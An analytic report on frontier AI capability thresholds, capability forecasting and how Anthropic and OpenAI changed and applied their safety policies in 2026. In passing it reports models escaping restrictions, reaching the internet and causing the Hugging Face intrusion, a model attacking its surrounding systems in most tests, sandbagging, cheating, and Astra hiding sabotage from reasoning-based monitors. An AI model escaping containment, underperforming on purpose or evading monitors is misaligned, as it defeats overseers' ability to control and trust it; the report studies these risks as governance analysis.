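A developer may misclassify a failure even after it happens. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security problem and only later traced it to models that had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

A developer can prepare for surprises without knowing what they will be. For example, it can decide in advance that if a model leaves its test environment, the test stops until someone has investigated, whatever the cause. OpenAI now plans something similar for training runs, with thresholds based on how serious the misbehaviour is. The worst cases would require immediate containment, and milder ones changes during the run or before the next one.

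Thresholds set early may also be wrong. Experts' estimates of risk can differ by a factor of ten, and a threshold chosen before the model exists could be much too strict or much too lax. Waiting would remove only some of this uncertainty, because much of it is about how many criminals would attempt an attack and what a test score means in the real world, and the new model's score would not resolve either. Researchers do need the finished model to run a trial of how much it helps novices. The early threshold should therefore be provisional and include a safety margin. But a developer with no early threshold would have to choose its first one when it had the most to gain from a lenient one.

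A fixed rule can also outlast its usefulness, as a promise to act at 60% on Cybench would have done. A company that expects critics to hold it to an outdated rule has a reason to write a vague one from the start. Allowing revisions would ease both problems, but thresholds that a company can revise whenever it likes aren't really fixed.

### Rules for changing a threshold

Loosening a pairing should be harder than tightening one, because loosening it by mistake could kill people, while tightening it by mistake wastes time and money. A developer might let any senior safety official tighten a pairing at once, even during a training run. Loosening it would need the agreement of someone who is not responsible for meeting the release date.

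Campos and colleagues recommend a similar separation for all decisions about risk. Senior managers make the decisions, and a chief risk officer, who is not responsible for any of the risks, advises and challenges them. The board oversees the managers, and independent auditors check whether the whole system works. Without the risk officer, they expect managers to put deadlines ahead of concerns about risk. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees safety, and a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders advises leadership but can only make recommendations. Anyone relying on OpenAI's thresholds would want to know whether leadership can loosen one against the group's advice.

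The published reason for a change should concern the risk, not an inconvenient new result. In the earlier worked example, the safeguards had to block 75% of attacks. If a new study found that a model with the same test score gave each attack only half the assumed chance of success, the company could lower the requirement to 50% and publish its calculation. The tolerance would still be 1% per year, and outsiders could check the study. It would be much harder for a company to justify raising its capability threshold from 60% to 70% just after its new model scored 64%.

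Competition is harder to deal with. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release, but said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. The check on overall risk may also be easy to pass, because once one dangerous model is available, each additional one may seem to add little risk. Every company could then loosen its rules in turn.

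If a looser threshold applies only to models whose training has not yet begun, a company can't use it to pass a model that has just failed. But large developers rarely have a gap between training one model and the next. In May and June 2026, for example, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several new research models. A company that loosens a threshold should therefore list the models that remain under the old one, including those it never plans to release.

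## Can developers predict which thresholds a new model will cross?

The company in the earlier example has to start its 12-month security upgrade 7 months before a 5-month training run begins, so it needs to forecast what the model will be able to do. Researchers can forecast a model's training loss quite well, but thresholds concern its ability to do dangerous tasks, which is much harder to forecast.

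### From training loss to dangerous tasks

Language models first learn by predicting the next fragment of text, and loss measures how wrong their predictions are. As developers use more computing power, loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. One common form is:

*Loss = floor + A ÷ (computing power)^b*

The floor is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because no model can predict text perfectly. The developer trains several small models, fits the floor, A and b to their losses, and extends the curve to the model it plans to build. Suppose the small models' loss above the floor falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in computing power. A model with 100 times the computing power should then have about half as much loss above the floor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

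This works because loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so luck on any one of them barely affects it. For the same reason, loss is a poor measure of any single skill. A model could become much better at hacking while its average prediction barely improved.

Dangerous tasks also tend to have many steps. For example, Anterola and colleagues chose a simulated attack with 32 steps as an indicator. If a model must get every step right and succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 52% of the time. A developer could predict the model's reliability at each step to within a few percentage points and still not know whether the model would cross a threshold. Real models can retry a failed step, so their overall success rate may rise less steeply with per-step reliability, but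 the developer would have to know how much less.

Loss also describes only the first stage of training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add skills afterwards, and a finished model can do better if it works on a problem for longer. Even the link between loss and general ability can weaken. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure calculated from loss, broke from its earlier trend while two broad indices of capability did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs.

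### Forecasts from public models

To build a scaling law for a particular task, a developer would normally have to train many models of different sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) instead used about 100 models that were already public. They found that a few underlying factors could account for the models' scores on many tests, and that model families differed only in how efficiently they turned computing power into those factors.

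Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Ruan and colleagues found that several of them follow an S-shaped curve, flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. They could use results from small models to predict where the curve would rise. They could also use GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would do as an agent, working through multi-step tasks with tools.

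For planning, the method has a drawback, as Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. The forecaster must first test some models from the new family, which may not exist yet. They looked for a method that needs only a release date, and compared six candidates. The one they eventually used has two steps:

*Elo rating = c × release date + d*

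*Test score = S-curve of (e × Elo rating + f)*

An Elo rating summarises how often people prefer a model's answers to those of its rivals on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. The first formula predicts the general ability of the best models on a given date, and the second converts that into a predicted score on a specific test.

To check the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each method to the older models and predicted the scores of the newer ones. For the best models of each period, the Elo method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for predicting test scores directly from release dates. A more complicated version had an error of 8.2 points, but it required scores on several tests, which many leading models lacked.

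They then forecast how agents would perform in January 2026, about a year ahead. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, they predicted 54% for agents with a simple set-up and 87% for agents with the best public one. On Cybench, the hacking test from the fictional pairing, they predicted 55% and 66%. If a company had set a threshold of 60% on Cybench, whether the forecast crossed it would have depended on how much effort testers put into the agent's set-up.

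The Cybench forecast was probably much too low, since by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task it was given. The software forecast seems to have been closer. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, put the best score at about 75% in August 2025, up from about 64% that spring. At that pace it would have reached the high 80s by January, though progress usually slows as scores approach the maximum. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because the forecasts left out models' growing ability to use more computing power while answering. That may explain the error on Cybench, where they had few results from well-optimised agents.

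### How quickly the time horizon is growing

Many forecasters now use a measure with no maximum score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it should complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The tasks mostly involve software.

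In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Over the 7 months between the start of the security upgrade and the start of training, the horizon would grow almost fourfold:

*2^(7 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.9*

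Suppose the company made its forecast 12 months before training ended, when the best models had a horizon of 10 hours, and its threshold was 40 hours. If it had assumed that horizons double every 7 months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, it would have expected about 33 hours at the end of training and concluded that the model would stay below the threshold. At the newer rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in those 12 months, so the best models would reach 40 hours around the time training began and about 100 hours by the time it ended.

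Individual models don't follow the trend exactly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes earlier, reasonably compelling arguments that the horizon could have reached 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over 2 hours.

The next well-documented surprise was in the other direction. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The best measured model at the time had a horizon of about 5 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the original forecast, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so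 neither forecast can be scored reliably.

It's also unclear how much of the trend carries over to other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautioned that tasks without such a check may not have sped up as much. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

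*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real work inside those companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for three days. It is less reassuring about hacking, which is more like METR's tasks than like office work in that an attacker can choose the target and can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

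### When the measurements are wrong

Once training is under way, the developer can test the model itself, but the tests can be wrong too.

One cause is weak elicitation. With a simple set-up, Pimpale and colleagues got a score of about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best public set-up known to use the same model scored 62.2%, with better tools and prompts and more computing power for each task. A developer that tested only the simple set-up would have underestimated the score the model could reach by almost half.

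The same gap shows how much more capable a model can become after release. If testers don't build the better set-up, customers or criminals may build it later. Cotra expects further gains from organising agents into teams, in which some agents divide up a long project and others do the pieces. A test of a single agent would not detect those gains.

Tests that have become too easy, as Cybench did, can't set a precise upper limit on a model's ability. METR's tasks included 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for its estimated 12-hour time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more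 than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million.

Even the human completion times are often estimates. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR used 31 tasks of 8 hours or more but had timed people on only 5 of them. Results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set for that update, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

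Analysts disagree about whether the remaining errors make time horizons too high or too low. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for uncertain human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% reduction is possible. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. In that analysis, a consistent error in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times too high or too low, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The growth rate therefore seems more reliable than the horizon of any particular model.

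Even at a constant growth rate, some doublings can be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Models could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also rises this slowly over some range of longer tasks, a model could cross a threshold in that range unusually quickly.

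The hardest error to measure comes from models that recognise tests. A model might do badly on purpose if it had learned that a high score leads to restrictions. METR looked for this in GPT-5 by having an AI system review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it also caught many cases of cheating, which can make a score too high. METR gained further confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. The conclusion therefore depended partly on the accuracy of OpenAI's answers and partly on the model's written reasoning being an accurate record of what it was doing. A developer can't simply cover this error with a larger safety margin, because a model that hides its abilities could hide any amount of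 them.

### How often to test

Frequent tests reduce the risk that a model crosses a threshold between tests. The table continues the example of a 40-hour threshold, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. It shows the highest result at which the developer can wait for the next test without acting. The last column allows for a test that underestimates the horizon by a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler considered.

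| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Highest safe result if the test is exact | Highest safe result if the test could be 2.3 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours | 14 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 22 hours | 10 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 13 hours | 5 hours |

A company that tests its models every month can let them become about two and a half times as capable before it has to act, compared with a company that tests every six months. More frequent tests don't reduce the measurement error, though. If the human times are wrong, every test will be wrong in the same direction, and the company needs either better tests or a larger margin.

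The table is calculated for a company that can switch on its protections at once. If the protections take another three months, the safe result with monthly tests and an uncertain measurement falls from 14 hours to 8. The table also uses a steady growth rate, but models improve in jumps. METR's estimate rose from about 5 hours to 12 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months apart. On the 3.6-month trend, it would have risen by about 60%. Such jumps are one reason to test at set increases in computing power during a training run, as Campos and colleagues recommend, and not only at fixed time intervals.

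### Anthropic's AI-research threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold because of models it had not yet built. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One danger is that the company's models could improve faster than its staff can understand or control them.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" such a doubling. This wording was in the version Anthropic put into effect on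 8 July, so the company did not add it in November to fit the result.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators suggested a less than twofold acceleration. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

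Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a securities filing. It published three versions of that description in about two weeks, which Zinner compares:

- **26 October:** the original filing warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** an amendment added that this had already happened in the past. It also said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
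- **10 November:** a second amendment said that Anthropic had now met the threshold. The company based this on the models it expected to build and on how fast it was progressing overall, and not on the performance of its current models.

Anthropic had published the system card, a technical document, for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. In it, the company said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. But someone who read only the system card would not have known that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met.

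A trigger based on expectations can give a company more time than one based on results, because test scores rise only after researchers have done the work that improves them. If Anthropic needed six months of results to be sure that progress had doubled, models' time horizons could triple in the meantime, even at the current rate.

Anthropic had also used its earlier warning to prepare. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all participants in its public reward programme combined. It planned to reach this goal by January 2027 and did so on 6 October, a month before it declared the threshold met. The measures its policy calls for at this threshold include stronger jailbreak testing, recording critical AI development work, and using AI to look for suspicious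 behaviour by staff or models.

But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so readers can't later tell whether the forecast was right. METR had seen more, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic withheld it out of a reasonable concern that the details could help other AI developers move faster, but the public therefore has to take the determination on trust.

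In this case, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its forecast. A company under more pressure could use the same freedom to forecast slower progress and delay a burdensome mitigation. The declaration may also have been relatively easy for Anthropic to make, since the policy didn't require it to stop training and the company was still "evaluating the implications". A stricter rule would require the developer to give an outside evaluator a dated, numerical forecast, such as a 70% chance that progress will have doubled by June. The evaluator could then report how accurate the company's forecasts had been while keeping the details secret.

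### How much warning is enough?

A developer can plan its protections with a much less accurate forecast than it would need to predict a test score. The company in the earlier example has a best model with a measured horizon of 10 hours and a threshold of 40 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, its models will reach the threshold in about 7 months. If the measurement is 2.3 times too low, they will reach it in about 3 months, and if it is 2.3 times too high, in 11 to 12 months. The security upgrade takes 12 months, so the company should start now in all three cases.

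When growth is this fast, even a large measurement error causes only a fairly small error in the predicted date. An error in the growth rate matters more the further away the threshold is. With a doubling time of 7 months, the company would have 14 months before it crossed the threshold and could wait two months before starting the upgrade. But if it waited and the faster rate was right, it would cross the threshold about 7 months before the upgrade was ready.

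The company doesn't need to think the model is likely to cross the threshold, either. In the earlier cost example, starting early was worthwhile if the model had more than about a 5% chance of needing the upgrade. A forecaster who can't say whether the chance is 30% or 70% can still tell the company that it should start early.

Shorter preparation times would make forecasting easier. If the company kept most of its stronger security ready and could finish the upgrade in 2 months instead of 12, the horizon would grow by about half during the upgrade, instead of tenfold. Shorter preparation is especially useful for biological weapons and other dangers that lack a long record of comparable measurements to extrapolate.

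Pimpale and colleagues' forecasting method had a typical error of almost ten percentage points even when they tested it on past models, and its Cybench forecast was off by much more. A forecast this rough can't justify leaving the protections out. A developer arguing that its new model is below a threshold still has to test that model.

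## Have developers fixed their thresholds in advance and kept to them?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published capability thresholds before their models reached them. They were slower to decide how much protection each threshold would require, and Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their rules as their models approached the thresholds. The rules still had some effect, since both companies strengthened their protections when they couldn't show that a model was below a threshold.

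### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a dangerous capability before the matching protections were ready.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which grew over time. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The promise therefore depended on what rivals did, although many people read it as unconditional.

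The 2023 policy also set many details of testing in advance. It required Anthropic to run its tests every three months and keep a sixfold scaling buffer between the models it tested and the danger point. After a year, Anthropic reported several lapses. One round of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

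Anthropic then relaxed the rules it had broken. In October 2024, version 2.0 of its policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, dropped the fixed buffer, and replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic explained that the three-month cycle had left teams too little time to improve their tests, that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that nobody could yet calculate the right buffer. These explanations are reasonable, but the changes moved decisions from before training to after it. In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

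The policy's first serious test came in May 2025. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements of ASL-3, the level it was about to need, so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, including filters for dangerous requests and stronger security for the weights. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but could no longer rule it out.

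Anthropic thus accepted a demanding requirement on uncertain evidence, as a company that takes its thresholds seriously should. The change to the insider rule is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users sharing a jailbreak than from the few employees able to steal the weights. That may be right, but Anthropic lowered the mitigation threshold a week before it had to meet it, so outsiders can't tell whether the argument or the deadline prompted the change. The protections were also incomplete for the first 11 months, because the biological weapons filters did not run on contractors' chats.

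### Version 3.0

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous model.

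Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a more distant one, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause, and divided the required mitigations into those Anthropic would carry out regardless of what its rivals did and those it recommended for the whole industry. The table shows this division in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

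| Capability threshold | What Anthropic plans to do by itself | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
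| The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Staff rely heavily on a model that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later catastrophe more likely | Describe its capabilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that it will not commit such sabotage |
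| AI can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Pursue security research, record and analyse critical development work, and submit Risk Reports to outside review | Make a strong argument that covers attacks by leading states and by the company's own insiders, including its chief executive |

Most of the difficult mitigations are now in the right-hand column. In its old policy, Anthropic committed to some of them unilaterally, including security comparable to RAND's level 4. It now describes them as goals it will work and lobby for, but doesn't promise to meet them if its competitors don't. Only the first row still comes close to a complete pairing, because ASL-3 is a definite standard that Anthropic already meets.

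The required "strong argument" is essentially a safety case. Anthropic prefers it to a list of controls, which it has found "overly rigid" for future capabilities, but concedes that two developers could have very different ideas of a good argument. It proposes that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the pause?

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on all developers. If the most careful one paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. In the earlier example of five companies each imposing a 1% yearly risk, a pause by one would reduce the total only from almost 5% to almost 4%. If the pause helped a less careful company take the lead, the total might not fall at all.

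But each of the five could use the same reasoning, and then nobody would pause. Anthropic's partial solution is to make promises that depend on its competitors. If it had clear evidence that no rival would soon match a model past the AI-research threshold, it would delay its own work until it could make the strong argument. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every rival close to matching such a model could make that argument and that its own protections were weaker than theirs. But if a close rival had poor protections, neither promise would require a delay. Anthropic thinks this situation is likely enough that it redesigned its policy around it.

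Holden Karnofsky, who had set out the general form of if-then commitments in 2024, led the work on version 3.0. Williams and Freund summarise his and Anthropic's reasons. One was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold, since crossing one could trigger a pause or very expensive mitigations. Karnofsky also stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken, argued that RAND's level 5 was not currently possible, and saw little prospect of sufficient regulation.

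The February decision on Opus 4.6 fits the point about incentives, because Anthropic relied on subjective judgement to conclude that the model was below a threshold that would have brought new obligations. Nothing shows that the incentive affected the judgement, but a reader would have had trouble telling if it had. Under the new policy, crossing a threshold changes less, so Anthropic has less reason to avoid admitting it. In November it declared the AI-research threshold met before it had built the models in question.

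Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its commitment to pause was binding, then pointed to the exceptions when it wanted to drop the commitment. Williams and Freund understood the loss of trust, and their first reaction was "rather negative". They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because disclosing a high risk in a report that defends the release wouldn't cause the alarm that a pause would. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitment without the new reporting.

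Williams and Freund became more favourable to Anthropic's policy after studying the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a promise it would break under pressure seemed worse to them than an honest statement of its limits. The policy did not weaken any protections already in place, and its new Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But Anthropic still chooses its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund thought it could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability level. They added that if regulation is the real answer to the collective action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

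Their argument for honesty is persuasive about the pause. It doesn't explain why Anthropic also had to give up specifying protections several levels ahead, since a company can describe the security a future model would need without promising to pause if it can't provide that security. The industry-wide recommendations specify some of these protections, but terms such as "roughly in line with" RAND's level 4 leave a lot to later judgement.

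Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April, it stated that it could still choose to pause, and it authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May, it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

The July revision clarified that the AI-research threshold would not be met if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. That makes the threshold harder to reach in one respect. The revision took effect a week before Anthropic assessed its models for the August Risk Report, so those models must already have been in development. The new wording probably didn't decide the result, because Anthropic put the acceleration below twofold anyway, but applying changes only to future models would have removed any doubt.

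### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, while one that reaches Critical creates an unprecedented danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment |
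| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

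When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it dropped persuasion from the areas it tracks. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, partly because it couldn't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. The revision defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability, so it isn't a complete risk tolerance.

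OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence. For each deployment, staff also choose how to measure each safeguard and what value it must reach. These are effectively control indicators and mitigation thresholds, though OpenAI doesn't call them that, and its framework gives only examples of them. An outsider can therefore know roughly when OpenAI will require stronger safeguards, but not how strong they will be.

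The framework was even less detailed for Critical models, committing OpenAI only to halt development until it had specified the safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but it had not done so when Astra approached it.

### Astra and the pauses of 2026

When OpenAI announced that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, it paused only the activities that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later said that smaller-scale work continued while it raised the standards for larger training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers a further pause that autumn.

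| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | Paused some frontier reinforcement learning for two weeks | The incident |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Tests that could not rule out the Critical threshold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run it had held back | New safety and security requirements were in place |
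| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | Its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when it "specified" the new standards. If the controls it announced on 7 August count as a standard, it had one almost from the start and could continue work that met it. If they don't, some development continued while the company was still writing the standard. The framework doesn't make clear whether such controls count, which is a weakness of promising to choose a mitigation threshold later.

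The threshold clearly changed what happened to Astra, but the two broadest pauses followed incidents rather than test results. Models had broken out of their restrictions in July, and one had reached the internet in September. A capability threshold would not have triggered a pause in either case. The Otago Daily Times published a further report, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, in late September.

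The evidence for rating Astra Critical was strong. The model scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code in Chrome. Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had known about. In other tests with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

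OpenAI then had to show that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, both against criminals and against the model's own misbehaviour. It reported these results:

- **Misuse:** on a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Breaking out:** OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests. Astra never did.
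- **Everyday work:** in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not publish the values it required, so readers can't tell whether a refusal rate of 91.5% is ample or far too low. If each rephrased request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, about 59% of attackers would get past the refusals within ten tries. Astra also has separate filters, monitoring and stricter treatment of risky accounts, so the true success rate should be much lower, but readers can't calculate it.

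Some of the fall in flags could also be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to see, because the monitors rely partly on Astra's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes hide sabotage. The tests in which Astra never attacked its surroundings are better evidence, because an attempt would have been visible.

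OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it. OpenAI judged for itself that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it had published a numerical mitigation threshold while it was still planning Astra, others could have checked that judgement.

By then, OpenAI had a second set of thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to satisfy new laws. Under this framework, OpenAI assigns models to one of three risk tiers in each of four areas, and each tier has its own mitigations. One area is loss of control, which OpenAI doesn't assess as a category under its Preparedness Framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project found no published tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It may have assessed the tiers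 privately, but outsiders can't check whether a company has applied the right mitigations for a tier it hasn't announced.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) went further, describing this as rewriting the whole rulebook.

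The first substantial result, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, came on 28 September, during the autumn pause. It proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

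According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation should cover three kinds of protection. The developer has to show that training won't teach the model bad behaviour, for example by finding and repairing tasks that a model can pass by cheating. It also has to isolate the model and keep attacking that isolation to find weaknesses, and monitor the model closely enough to catch known types of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

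The review then works as follows:

1. The training team prepares the safety case.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent report.
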